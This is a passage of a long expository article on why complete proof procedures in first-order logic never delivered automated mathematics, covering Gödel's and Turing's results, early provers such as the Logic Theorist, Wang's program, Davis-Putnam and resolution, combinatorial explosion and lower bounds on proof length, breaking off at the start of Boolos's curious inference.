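# Why complete proof procedures never delivered automated mathematics

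## What a complete proof procedure guarantees

Automated theorem proving is the branch of logic and computer science that deals with programs for finding proofs of mathematical statements. By 1930 logicians had the pieces of a complete proof procedure, a mechanical method that eventually finds a proof of every statement that follows from a given set of axioms. By 1936 they also knew that no such method can always detect when no proof exists. Programmers began running such procedures in the late 1950s, and the pioneers considered mathematics an obvious application. The guarantee of completeness was sound, but in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* (2024), Avigad found that the technology had had almost no impact on mathematics and that few working mathematicians had ever used it.

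### First-order logic and formal proof

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. It has variables that stand for objects, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and two quantifiers, "for every" and "there exists". The quantifiers range over objects and never over properties, hence "first-order". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) has an example small enough to do by hand. It starts from three assumptions:

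1. For every x, P(x) or Q(x).
2. For every x, if P(x) then R(x).
3. For every x, if Q(x) then R(x).

The conclusion to prove is that there exists an x with R(x). One direct proof picks an arbitrary object, names it a, and continues:

4. P(a) or Q(a). (From 1, with a for x.)
5. If P(a) then R(a). (From 2.)
6. If Q(a) then R(a). (From 3.)
7. R(a). (From 4, 5 and 6, by cases.)
8. There exists an x such that R(x). (From 7.)

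This is a formal proof, a finite sequence of steps in which each step is an axiom (or here an assumption) or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. P might mean "is even", Q "is odd" and R "is a whole number", but a clerk or a program can check the proof without knowing that, by comparing patterns of symbols.

The rules must never lead from true statements to a false one. This property, called soundness, matters more than completeness because it is worse for a program to derive falsehoods than to miss some truths.

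### Two theorems with confusing names

Soundness guarantees that whatever the rules prove follows from the axioms. Completeness is the converse, that the rules can prove whatever follows from the axioms, and it depends on a definition of "follows". An interpretation consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each of the symbols P, Q, R and so on. A model of a set of axioms is an interpretation that makes them all true, and a statement follows from the axioms if it is true in every one of their models. Nobody could check this by going through the interpretations one by one, since there are infinitely many of them and many contain infinitely many objects.

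Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 doctoral thesis, published in 1930, that every first-order statement true under all interpretations has a formal proof using the rules in David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann's 1928 textbook. Likewise, every first-order statement that follows from a set of axioms has a formal proof from those axioms.

The outline in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) shows why. It considers a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ contains no quantifiers, and expands it into longer and longer finite pieces: first ψ(x₀, x₁), then ψ(x₀, x₁) and ψ(x₁, x₂), and so on. A piece has a solution if some assignment of true and false to its basic statements makes the whole piece true. If some piece has no solution, a finite proof refutes the original statement. Gödel showed that if every piece has a solution, solutions can be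 combined, along an infinite branch of a tree, into a single interpretation in which the statement is true.

To prove a statement A, one applies the procedure to its negation. If A is true in every interpretation, not-A is true in none, so the procedure refutes not-A by finding an impossible piece after finitely many steps. Otherwise no piece is impossible, which depends on all the infinitely many pieces at once.

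A year later Gödel published the incompleteness theorem, which is compatible with the completeness theorem because the two use "complete" in different senses. The completeness theorem shows that first-order logic needs no further rules. The incompleteness theorem is about theories, which are lists of axioms for some subject. If a theory's axioms are consistent, a machine can recognise them, and they suffice for basic arithmetic, then there is some statement A for which they prove neither A nor not-A.

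Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems can both apply to the same theory without conflict. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, it is true in some of their models and false in others. The sentence therefore does not follow from the axioms, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of it. For the usual theories, the sentence Gödel constructed is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in certain "non-standard" models of the same axioms. A complete proof procedure for such a theory can prove everything that follows from its axioms, but not everything that is true of the whole numbers.

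### Listing every string

The simplest complete procedure is exhaustive search. It lists all strings over a finite alphabet in which formal proofs can be written, starting with those of length 1, then length 2, and so on. It checks whether each string is a formal proof whose last line is the target statement, and stops at the first one that is. Any proof of the target has finite length, there are only finitely many strings of each length, and each check ends, so the procedure will find a proof if one exists.

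Alan Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave a neater version, a machine K that finds all the provable formulas of first-order logic. As a footnote explains, each proof can be treated as a sequence of choices between 0 and 1 and read as a number, so the machine can carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. Later writers called generating all possible proofs until one fits the "British Museum algorithm". *Early History of ATP* contrasts it with an early program that worked by rules of thumb.

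The listing halts on the example above. The proof is eight short lines, a couple of hundred symbols at most, and the search reaches it after a finite but enormous number of strings.

Without assumption 3, the conclusion no longer follows. In a world with a single object that has property Q and lacks P and R, assumptions 1 and 2 are true and the conclusion is false, so by soundness no proof exists. A person sees this in a moment, but the listing goes on rejecting strings forever. An observer who finds it still running after a year has learned almost nothing about whether it will stop, because there is no computable bound on proof length that would tell them when to give up. A better program could also look for small counterexamples and would stop on this case, but no program that finds every proof can also stop on every unprovable statement.

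Validity in first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that some procedure can confirm every valid formula but may run forever on one that is not valid. Davis and Putnam distinguished "proof procedures" from "decision procedures" on this basis in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, one of the papers that brought these methods to computers around 1960. A proof procedure eventually finds a proof of any valid formula, but usually searches forever when the formula is not valid. They add in a footnote that this is the best one can hope for.

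### Why no decision procedure exists

Hilbert's school had hoped for a stronger procedure. In 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which asks for a procedure that determines, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. By the completeness theorem, this is equivalent to determining whether the formula is provable. Jack Copeland's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects views on what was at stake. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group, spoke in 1921 of a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians hand over the proving of theorems to hired labourers. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy expected in 1928 that no such system of rules existed, and was glad, because otherwise "our activities as mathematicians would come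 to an end".

Alonzo Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that there is no such procedure. Turing's argument has two parts, and the first is about machines alone. Suppose a machine D could tell, for any machine and any input, whether that machine ever prints the symbol 0. Build a machine E that takes the description of a machine M and uses D to find out whether M, given its own description, ever prints 0. If D answers no, E prints 0; if D answers yes, E never prints it. Now give E its own description. E prints 0 exactly when it does not, so D cannot exist. (This is a compact modern form; Turing's own version works with machines that print infinite sequences of digits.)

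The second part applies the result to logic. For each machine M, Turing wrote down a formula of first-order logic expressing that if a machine starts with a blank tape and follows M's rules, 0 appears on the tape at some step. This formula is provable exactly when M prints 0. If M prints 0, a proof can follow the machine's moves one at a time until the 0 appears. Conversely, if the formula is provable, M prints 0, because provable formulas are true. A decision procedure for provability would therefore do what D would do. The published formula contained slips, which Turing corrected the next year after Paul Bernays pointed them out, and the argument still held.

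Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular statements that a system neither proves nor disproves, whereas Turing showed that no general method can determine which statements are provable. If a theory's axioms settled every statement, then running K until either a statement A or its negation appeared would be a decision procedure for that theory. Incompleteness rules out this method for arithmetic and anything stronger.

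Logicians had decision procedures for some narrower classes of statements well before 1936. Leopold Löwenheim's, from 1915, covers formulas that mention only properties of single objects, and Mojżesz Presburger's, from 1929, covers the arithmetic of addition.

### Mathematics as a single search

All this matters to mathematicians because first-order logic can express nearly everything they do. The standard foundation of mathematics is ZFC, the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms for sets together with the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* explains how numbers, functions, groups and spaces can all be built as sets, so that every theorem of mathematics can be deduced from these axioms in first-order logic. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, because it includes two templates with one instance for each formula, but a program can recognise any instance.

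Once a conjecture is translated into the language of sets, a computer can alternate between two exhaustive searches, one for a proof and the other for a proof of the negation. If ZFC settles the conjecture either way, one of the searches ends. For some questions, both would run forever. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, that every infinite set of real numbers is either the size of the whole numbers or the size of all the reals. The axioms neither prove nor disprove it, assuming they are consistent.

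The program for such a search is tiny. Turing machines, the idealised computers of the 1936 paper, run on a finite table of instructions with one row for each internal "state". BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine that lists all possible proofs from ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts if it comes to a proof of 0 = 1. The smallest known version had 432 states in August 2025, and Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced this to 215 on 21 October 2026. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, because by another of Gödel's theorems a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

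Proof assistants now routinely do the checking half of the listing procedure. In these programs, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the machine checks them. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. Mathematicians using Lean usually write short commands called tactics, which build the formal proof, and a core component called the kernel then accepts or rejects the result. The kernel's verdict does not depend on where the proof came from. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows within the declared logic and axioms. A person still has to check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

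Lean's foundation is a type theory, which classifies every mathematical object by its type and is richer than first-order logic with set axioms on top. But Paulson (2022), in *Is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory the foundation of mathematics?*, points out that the type theory behind Lean and Coq is surprisingly close in strength to ZF. The exhaustive listing also works for any system whose proofs a machine can check. A program lists the strings, runs the kernel on each, and stops at the first one the kernel accepts. For first-order logic, the completeness theorem adds that the provable statements are exactly those that follow from the axioms.

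Turing returned to the exhaustive listing in 1939, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. A formal logic usually permits many steps at any stage of a proof, and Turing called the ability to pick out the profitable ones "ingenuity". For theoretical purposes, one can assume an unlimited supply of ingenuity, or else imagine every proof as a search through the list of all theorems. "In this way," Turing wrote, "ingenuity is replaced by patience." But Turing thought it better not to make this replacement when informally discussing how mathematicians reason.

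The completeness theorem guarantees that a proof is somewhere on the list, but it sets no limit on the time needed to reach it. An alphabet of 50 symbols yields about 10^170 strings of length 100, and 100 symbols is barely enough for a few lines of the toy proof above. Mathematicians nevertheless find proofs within a lifetime, and some programs have found them within hours, so they must rely on something other than exhaustive search. The remaining question is what that is and how much of it a machine can have.

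## The first complete provers and the growth of their search

In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed Presburger's decision procedure for the arithmetic of addition on the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The procedure eventually decides every statement in this arithmetic, which Church and Turing had shown to be impossible for first-order logic. But Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, recalled that the program did not perform very well and that its "great triumph" was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Logicians later found that it was slow because the procedure's running time grows faster than exponentially with the length of the statement.

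### The Logic Theorist and Wang's program

At about the same time, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program with no guarantee of completeness. It worked in the propositional calculus, the part of logic that has connectives but no quantifiers, using the version in Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. That version generates all its theorems from five axioms, mainly through the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It looked for a known theorem that turned into the target under some substitution. If it found none, it looked for a known "A implies B" whose B matched the target, and then tried to prove A, which might be easier.

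Newell, Shaw and Simon called their method heuristic, meaning that it often helped but might fail. They contrasted it with the British Museum algorithm, which lists all possible proofs. They estimated that this algorithm would take thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, which states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The Logic Theorist proved it in 12 minutes. It proved 38 of the book's first 52 theorems, and most of its 14 failures came from running out of time or memory. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

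That summer Hao Wang programmed a complete method for the same logic on an IBM 704. He reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that the program proved all of the roughly 220 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes. Reading cards and printing took all but three of those minutes. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds, and Theorem 2.31, on which the Logic Theorist had given up after 23 minutes, took about six.

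Wang's method also works backwards, but it never has to guess. Each line has a list of assumptions to the left of an arrow and a list of alternatives to the right, and it holds if at least one alternative is true whenever all the assumptions are. Every rule removes one connective. For theorem 2.45 the lines are:

1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

Removing "not" moves a statement across the arrow, and removing "or" on the right splits a statement into two alternatives. The last line has no connectives and has P on both sides, so it holds, and therefore so does the theorem. Every step reduces the number of connectives, so the procedure must stop. If the statement is not a theorem, the final lines give a counterexample.

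Wang complained that to argue for heuristics "by choosing a particularly inefficient algorithm seems hardly just", and he was right on that point. Newell, Shaw and Simon had set aside truth tables, the standard decision method, because they said these do not yield proofs in Whitehead and Russell's sense. But Davis notes that Emil Post's 1921 work in effect showed how to turn a truth table into such a proof.

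Davis thought, though, that Wang had not quite understood the purpose of the Logic Theorist. Its designers wanted a theory of how people solve problems, and they would have learned little about that from an efficient generator of propositional proofs. Many later provers used the designers' techniques of chaining backwards and setting subproblems. The two programs ran on different machines, so the difference in their times does not reflect the methods alone. The comparison was also limited to propositional logic, which has a decision procedure. Wang conceded that partial strategies were worth considering in areas with no efficient general algorithm, such as number theory and the whole of first-order logic.

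Even in the propositional calculus, Wang's method could require a lot of work. Whenever a rule produces two lines out of one, the work below that point doubles. One test statement had only three propositional letters, so its truth table has eight rows. But it contained "if and only if" thirteen times, and its complete proof had 2^14 − 1 lines, about 16,000. Wang estimated that printing the whole proof would take five hours. Without printing, the machine took just under half an hour to get the answer.

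Another program by Wang worked on the chapters of *Principia* that use quantifiers and equality, and proved about 85 per cent of their 150 or so theorems in about an hour. Wang found, somewhat to his surprise, that every one of these theorems can be rewritten with all its "for every" quantifiers ahead of all its "there exists" quantifiers. That class of statements has a decision procedure, so the program did not need a complete procedure for first-order logic, and *Principia* was a much easier test than it looked.

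### Herbrand's theorem

A prover for mathematics proper needs the whole of first-order logic. In 1957 almost every logician working in the United States attended a five-week summer institute at Cornell. Abraham Robinson (not the Robinson who later invented resolution) gave a short talk there recommending a theorem from Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis as a basis for general-purpose provers.

A small example shows what the theorem offers. Assume that everyone has a parent, and that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The conclusion to prove is that everyone has a grandparent. As in Gödel's argument, the procedure tries to refute the negation, so it supposes that somebody has no grandparent and calls this person a. It also replaces "has a parent" by a function f that picks out one parent of each person, a device due to Thoralf Skolem. With Parent(x, y) for "y is a parent of x", the problem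 becomes three clauses. A clause is a list of basic statements or their negations joined by "or", and its variables stand for everybody:

1. Parent(x, f(x))
2. not Parent(x, y), or not Parent(y, z), or Grandparent(x, z)
3. not Grandparent(a, z)

The symbols a and f produce an endless list of names: a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. Herbrand's theorem states that a set of clauses is contradictory exactly when finitely many of its instances, with names from this list in place of the variables, already contradict one another. Instances have no variables, so a program can test them with the methods of the propositional calculus. Here four are enough:

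- Parent(a, f(a))
- Parent(f(a), f(f(a)))
- not Parent(a, f(a)), or not Parent(f(a), f(f(a))), or Grandparent(a, f(f(a)))
- not Grandparent(a, f(f(a)))

A program cannot determine in advance which four instances it needs. Substituting the first three names in every possible way gives 33 instances, 27 of them from clause 2, which has three variables. Ten names give 1,020. A prover built on Herbrand's theorem therefore has to generate instances and test whether those generated so far contradict one another. Over the next five years, each task in turn was the bottleneck.

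### Testing and generating instances

Paul Gilmore published one of the first such programs in 1960. It proved "moderately complicated" sentences in up to two minutes on an IBM 704, but failed on some quite simple ones because of how it tested for contradiction. It multiplied the instances out into a list of alternatives, each a set of basic statements that would all have to be true, and searched every alternative for a statement and its negation.

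A formula that Davis and Putnam took from Gilmore's tests shows how quickly the number of alternatives grows. Each instance of it has three clauses, with one, three and four parts, so there are 12 ways to choose one part from each clause. Seven instances give 12^7 alternatives, or about 36 million, before any cancellation, and 25 instances give about 10^27. Gilmore's program ran for 21 minutes on this formula and completed seven substitutions without finding a proof. In the order that Davis and Putnam used, the contradiction first appears at the 25th instance.

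The failure of Gilmore's program on simple examples led Davis and Putnam to conclude that testing was the main obstacle, a view Davis later called optimistic and "rather naive". Their own method never multiplied out. It kept the instances as one long list of clauses and shrank the list by three rules:

- If some clause consists of p alone, p must be true, so strike out every clause that contains p and delete "not p" from the others.
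- If p occurs only without "not", or only with it, strike out all the clauses in which it occurs.
- Otherwise get rid of p by combining each clause that contains p with each clause that contains "not p", leaving p itself out of the result.

With these rules they settled Gilmore's formula by hand in 30 minutes. They tested for a contradiction after 10, 20 and 30 instances, and found one on the third test.

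George Logemann and Donald Loveland then programmed the procedure for another IBM 704, but the rule for combining clauses used up its memory. If p occurs in ten clauses and "not p" in ten others, the rule replaces those twenty with as many as a hundred. Davis, Logemann and Loveland replaced this rule with a splitting rule, described in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (1962). The program first supposes that p is false and looks for a contradiction, then supposes that p is true and looks again. While it examines the first case, it stores the second on magnetic tape. The new program proved Gilmore's formula in under two minutes. In just over two minutes, it also proved a formula that can be read as "uniform continuity implies continuity". It could handle 1,000 or 2,000 instances, compared with 10 or 20 for earlier programs.

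Davis and colleagues had hoped to prove theorems with some mathematical content, and found the results "somewhat disappointing". They explained why with an early algebra exercise that their program could not prove, that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse. The refutation needs only seven clauses without variables, and the contradiction between them is visible almost immediately. To find these clauses, the program had to substitute names for the six variables in the axioms. It numbered the available names 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of appearance, and tried every combination of six in order of their sum. The last combination it needed was (2, 3, 1, 5, 1, 3), whose sum is 15. There are 3,003 combinations with a sum of 14 or less and 5,005 with a sum of 15 or less, so the program had to go through between 3,003 and 5,005 combinations to reach the contradiction, but it filled its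 32,768 words of memory after about 1,300.

A rewritten program that made more use of tape might have held four times as many, just enough for this theorem. Davis and colleagues thought the extra capacity "really uninteresting". Putting the conclusion before the axioms, which makes no logical difference, changed the order of the names and raised the upper figure to 8,008. For the continuity formula, the program needed between 500 and 5,000 instances, depending on how the punched cards were shuffled. A search whose length depends this heavily on the order of the cards hardly uses the content of the problem.

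The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz had already found a way to avoid blind generation in 1960. He left the variables in place and looked for substitutions that would turn some pair of statements into opposites, so names were introduced only when needed to produce a contradiction. According to Davis, most later progress rests on this idea. But Prawitz's procedure went back to multiplying everything out, as Gilmore's had, and the resulting expansions were huge for all but the simplest problems. In 1963 Davis proposed combining Prawitz's use of variables with Davis and Putnam's clauses, and a group at Bell Laboratories wrote a program based on this proposal.

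### Unification and resolution

J. Alan Robinson, working at Argonne National Laboratory, had met the same difficulty. His first program relied on the mathematician at the keyboard to supply the names that the proof would need. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), he imagined a "benevolent and omniscient demon" who could supply them every time, and then gave a method that made the demon unnecessary.

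Resolution takes two clauses, one with a statement p and the other with "not p", removes both, and joins what is left. From "p or A" and "not p, or B" it derives "A or B". This is Davis and Putnam's rule for combining clauses, except that Robinson applied it to clauses that still contain variables. The statement in one clause can then differ from the negated statement in the other, as long as some substitution for their variables makes them identical. Finding that substitution is called unification.

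The unification algorithm reads two expressions from left to right and stops at the first place where they differ. If one of the differing items is a variable that does not occur inside the other item, the algorithm substitutes the other item for it throughout and continues. Otherwise the expressions cannot be made equal, and the algorithm reports failure. For example, Parent(a, y) and Parent(w, f(w)) differ first at a and w, so a replaces w, which leaves Parent(a, y) and Parent(a, f(a)). These differ at y and f(a), so f(a) replaces y, and the two expressions are then the same. Robinson proved that the algorithm finds the most general substitution, meaning that any other substitution that makes the expressions equal is a special case of it. A single resolution step can therefore stand for infinitely many steps between instances.

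With this rule the whole refutation of the grandparent problem takes three steps after clauses 1 to 3:

4. not Parent(a, y), or not Parent(y, z). (From 2 and 3, with a for x.)
5. not Parent(f(a), z). (From 1 and 4, with f(a) for y.)
6. The empty clause. (From 1 and 5, with f(f(a)) for z.)

The empty clause is a contradiction, because an "or" with nothing in it cannot be true, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Unification produced the name f(f(a)), a parent of a parent of a, so there was no need to list names until it appeared.

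Cancelling one opposing pair at a time is not enough to expose every contradiction. The clauses "P(x) or P(y)" and "not P(u), or not P(v)" contradict each other, but every such step leaves a clause with two parts, so the prover never reaches the empty clause. Robinson therefore let a step also merge statements within a clause when they unify, which textbooks now treat as a separate rule called factoring. With this addition, resolution reaches the empty clause from every contradictory set of clauses, so a prover needs no other rule of inference.

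The improvement over listing instances was enormous. In one of Robinson's examples, two clauses yield the empty clause in a single step, after a unification that a reader can check in a few minutes. A program that built up names level by level would have to go five levels deep, and those levels hold more than 10^60 names. *History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction* (Plaisted, 2015) cites an early paper by Larry Wos, also at Argonne, that gives the saving over Davis and Putnam's method as a factor of more than 10^50. Plaisted adds that faster propositional testing and a better order of names might shrink that factor. One of the first theorems the Argonne team proved was that a group is commutative if the square of every element is the identity. This is another early exercise, but a different kind of prover that Plaisted wrote in 1974 still had a lot of trouble with it.

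Robinson called the plain resolution procedure very inefficient, even though it was complete. In each round, it resolves every pair of clauses in every possible way and adds the results to the set. From "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is its successor", it derives that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and never stops. Robinson's paper therefore ends with rules for discarding clauses. One rule deletes any clause containing a statement that cannot be resolved with anything in the other clauses, which immediately ends the search in the number example. Another deletes a clause if a more general clause already covers it.

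These rules were not enough. Davis writes that people soon discovered plain resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof. Plaisted compares a resolution prover to a prolific but badly organised mathematician "filling notebooks with trivial deductions". Wang had met the same problem in 1958 with a program meant to form about half a million propositional statements and keep the interesting theorems. One statement in fourteen was a theorem, and after a few hours the program had produced so many pages that Wang did not try to analyse them.

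### How fast the clauses multiply

Saturation provers are programs that keep deriving new clauses from old ones until they reach a contradiction. In a crude model of their growth, a prover starts with 10 clauses and every pair yields exactly one new clause. The first round adds 45 clauses, one for each pair, making 55. The total is 1,540 after two rounds, 1,186,570 after three, and about 7 × 10^11 after four. Each round roughly squares the previous total and halves it, so the number of digits soon about doubles each round.

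The grandparent problem shows how much this exaggerates the growth. Its three clauses would grow to 6, then 21, then 231. Resolution in fact gives 6 clauses after the first round and 9 after the second, and reaches the empty clause in the third. Most pairs contain no opposites that unify, and different pairs often give the same result. In the second round, six new ways to resolve produce only three different clauses.

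If fewer pairs yield new clauses, the growth starts more slowly but follows the same pattern. With one pair in ten yielding a new clause, 10 clauses become about 15, 24, 53 and 188 in the first four rounds, then about 1,900, 190,000 and 1.8 billion in the next three. The crude model also underestimates some of the work, because some pairs yield several clauses, and clauses can get longer as the search goes on, which makes each one slower to handle.

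Logicians and computer scientists call this kind of growth a combinatorial explosion. The possibilities multiply so fast that extra computing power is soon used up. In the crude model, a computer producing a billion clauses a second would finish the fourth round in about twelve minutes but need about eight million years for the fifth. A computer a thousand times faster would still need nearly eight thousand years for the fifth round.

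In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion central to a critical survey of artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed it for much of the field's disappointment and thought it cancelled the gains from more powerful computers. Artificial intelligence researchers had at first been enthusiastic about resolution, but according to Plaisted they soon lost faith in such general methods and turned to expert systems, programs with detailed knowledge of one narrow area.

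The arithmetic supports Lighthill for a fixed procedure that tries everything, but it does not apply to a change of procedure. On the same formula and the same type of computer, an IBM 704, Gilmore's program stopped without finishing after 21 minutes, while Davis, Logemann and Loveland's program finished in under two. Resolution then removed the need to list names. The large gains between 1960 and 1965 came from better methods, all of which were complete.

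Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner, who built TPTP ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"), the standard library of test problems for provers, later named the point at which extra computing power stops helping a prover. They called it the Peter Principle Point, after the joke that employees rise to the level of their incompetence. TPTP's *Resource Limit Independence* uses the library's stored results to support the claim that every system has such a point, and that a linear increase in resources beyond it has little effect. This is an observation about existing provers, not a theorem, but it is what one would expect if each further round of search takes far more computation than all the earlier rounds together. People who compare provers can therefore set a modest time limit, provided it lies beyond every system's point, because a somewhat longer run would add few solved problems.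 A complete prover that has reached its point is still complete, because it would prove each theorem it has missed after finitely many more rounds, but another hour is seldom enough to finish them.

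## How long proofs can be and how hard short ones are to find

A complete prover can miss a theorem because every proof is too long for any computer to write down, or because a short proof exists but the prover never reaches it among the other clauses it generates. A better search helps only in the second case.

### No computable limit on length

Suppose there were a computable function b such that every provable formula of n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any given formula is provable by computing b(n) and checking every string up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this, so however fast a computable function b grows, some provable formula of n symbols has no proof of b(n) symbols or fewer. The same argument works for any sound and complete rules whose proofs a machine can check, so better rules may shorten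 many proofs but cannot provide a computable limit on proof length.

*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a family of short theorems with long proofs, which this argument does not provide. Each is a sentence of the form "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most N symbols", where T is a consistent theory of arithmetic and N is a large number. The sentence is true, and T can prove it by checking every string of up to N symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof in T has at least N^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number above 0. If N is 10^(10^10), the sentence stays short because N has a short definition, but the proof has at least 10^(ε × 10^10) symbols.

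Those sentences are about proofs, but the arithmetic of addition, for which Davis programmed a decision procedure in 1954, also has short truths whose shortest proofs are very long. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, cite a result that Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin published in 1974. For any axioms of this arithmetic that a program can recognise quickly, some true sentences of length n have shortest proofs of doubly exponential length, roughly 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c.

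### Pigeons and boxes

With weak rules, even an obvious statement can have only long proofs. The pigeonhole principle is the fact that if every pigeon is in a box and there are more pigeons than boxes, some box holds at least two pigeons. Take three pigeons, A, B and C, and two boxes, and let A1 mean that pigeon A is in box 1. To prove the principle, a resolution prover tries to refute the claim that no two pigeons share a box, which takes nine clauses:

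- Every pigeon is in a box: "A1 or A2", "B1 or B2", "C1 or C2".
- No two share box 1: "not A1, or not B1", "not A1, or not C1", "not B1, or not C1".
- No two share box 2: "not A2, or not B2", "not A2, or not C2", "not B2, or not C2".

Twelve resolution steps are enough to reach the empty clause. Six derive A2. B and C cannot both be in box 2, so one of them is in box 1, and A is therefore in box 2. The other six start from A2 and show that B and C must both be in box 1, which is a contradiction.

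With n boxes and n + 1 pigeons, the number of clauses grows roughly as n³/2, from 561 for ten boxes to 505,101 for a hundred. The refutations grow much faster. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that for large n every resolution refutation takes at least 2^(δn) steps, for some constant δ > 0, so no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the number of steps. A resolution prover can't avoid this by choosing clauses better, because no shorter refutation exists. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, note that several authors later extended Haken's technique to get further exponential bounds. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, reported that the prover SPASS took about 21 minutes on a desktop computer to prove the pigeonhole principle for n = 7.

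If 20 people have only 15 handouts, they know at once that some of them must share, because they can count. Resolution has no direct way to count, but proofs of such facts become short if the prover may also introduce names for compound statements, a system called extended resolution. The proof supposes that n + 1 pigeons are in n boxes with no sharing, then removes the last pigeon and the last box. If another pigeon was in the last box, it moves to the box that the removed pigeon left. This gives n pigeons in n − 1 boxes, still with no sharing. Each round introduces new names for "pigeon i is now in box j", and the rounds end with two pigeons in one box, which contradicts the assumption that none share. The whole proof has polynomial length.

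Haken's theorem therefore applies to resolution, and other rules can still prove the pigeonhole principle easily. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary textbook propositional logic also has polynomial-length proofs of it. A polynomial length can still be too long to be practical. Ketland gives an estimated upper bound of n^20 for Buss's proofs, which is 10^40 when n is 100.

### What a lemma saves

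A lemma is an intermediate statement that one proves once and can then use any number of times. Logicians call the rule behind this "cut". Given a proof of A, and a proof of C that assumes A, it allows one to conclude C. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to mechanically turn any proof with cuts into one without them.

Cut-free proofs suit a machine because every statement in them is a piece of the theorem or an instance of a piece. Wang's program could therefore work backwards from the theorem by taking connectives apart, without guessing. With cut, it would also have to find the intermediate statement A, which could be any statement.

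Proofs without lemmas can be much longer. Suppose that P(0) is true, that P(x) implies P(x + 1) for every x, and that the goal is P(1,024). Without lemmas, the proof uses the implication 1,024 times. With lemmas, one can first prove that P(x) implies P(x + 2) by using the implication twice, then use that lemma twice to prove that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and so on. Each new lemma needs only two uses of the one before, and the tenth gives P(1,024) directly from P(0). For a goal of P(2^30), thirty lemmas replace more than a billion uses of the implication.

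*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves that, for one family of theorems, every cut-free (lemma-free) proof has more than 2^n steps, while the length of proofs with lemmas grows only in proportion to n. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the lemmas, but the algorithm takes the long cut-free proof as input, so it compresses a proof already found.

Lemmas built on other lemmas can save far more. Under the same two assumptions about P, we call x a good exponent if, for every y, P(y) implies P(y + 2^x). Zero is a good exponent, because adding 2^0 is adding 1. If x is a good exponent then so is x + 1, because adding 2^x twice adds 2^(x+1). So "good exponent" satisfies the same two assumptions as P, and we can build another property on it in the same way, then another on that. Any good exponent x gives P(2^x), the next property up gives P(2^(2^x)), and each further level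 adds another 2 to the tower of exponents. A fairly short proof with n levels reaches a tower of n 2s.

A cut-free proof needs a separate instance of "P(x) implies P(x + 1)" for every number below the target. If the instance for some number m were missing, P could be true up to m and false after it, so everything the proof assumed would be true but its conclusion would be false.

Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, uses this construction and credits the original theorems to Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov. They showed in the late 1970s that removing lemmas (cuts) can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials, with no fixed limit on the tower's height. Buss brought the lower bound close to the known upper bound, in which the tower's height is about the depth to which connectives and quantifiers nest in the lemmas. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening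 of proofs after cut-elimination*, gives a formula that can be proved with cuts in at most 253 lines, while any resolution refutation of its negation needs at least 10^19,200 clauses.

Resolution provers reuse what they derive, and each derived clause is a small lemma. But a clause contains only basic statements and their negations, whereas the lemmas about exponents have nested quantifiers. Even a system that has cut available may still use it poorly. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much proofs in Lean could be shortened by proving repeated pieces only once. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible shortening, compared with 73 per cent in Lean's main library.

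### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a short first-order inference, "A Curious Inference", that nobody could ever prove in first-order logic by writing the proof out. It has five premises, in which s(x) is the number after x:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1)
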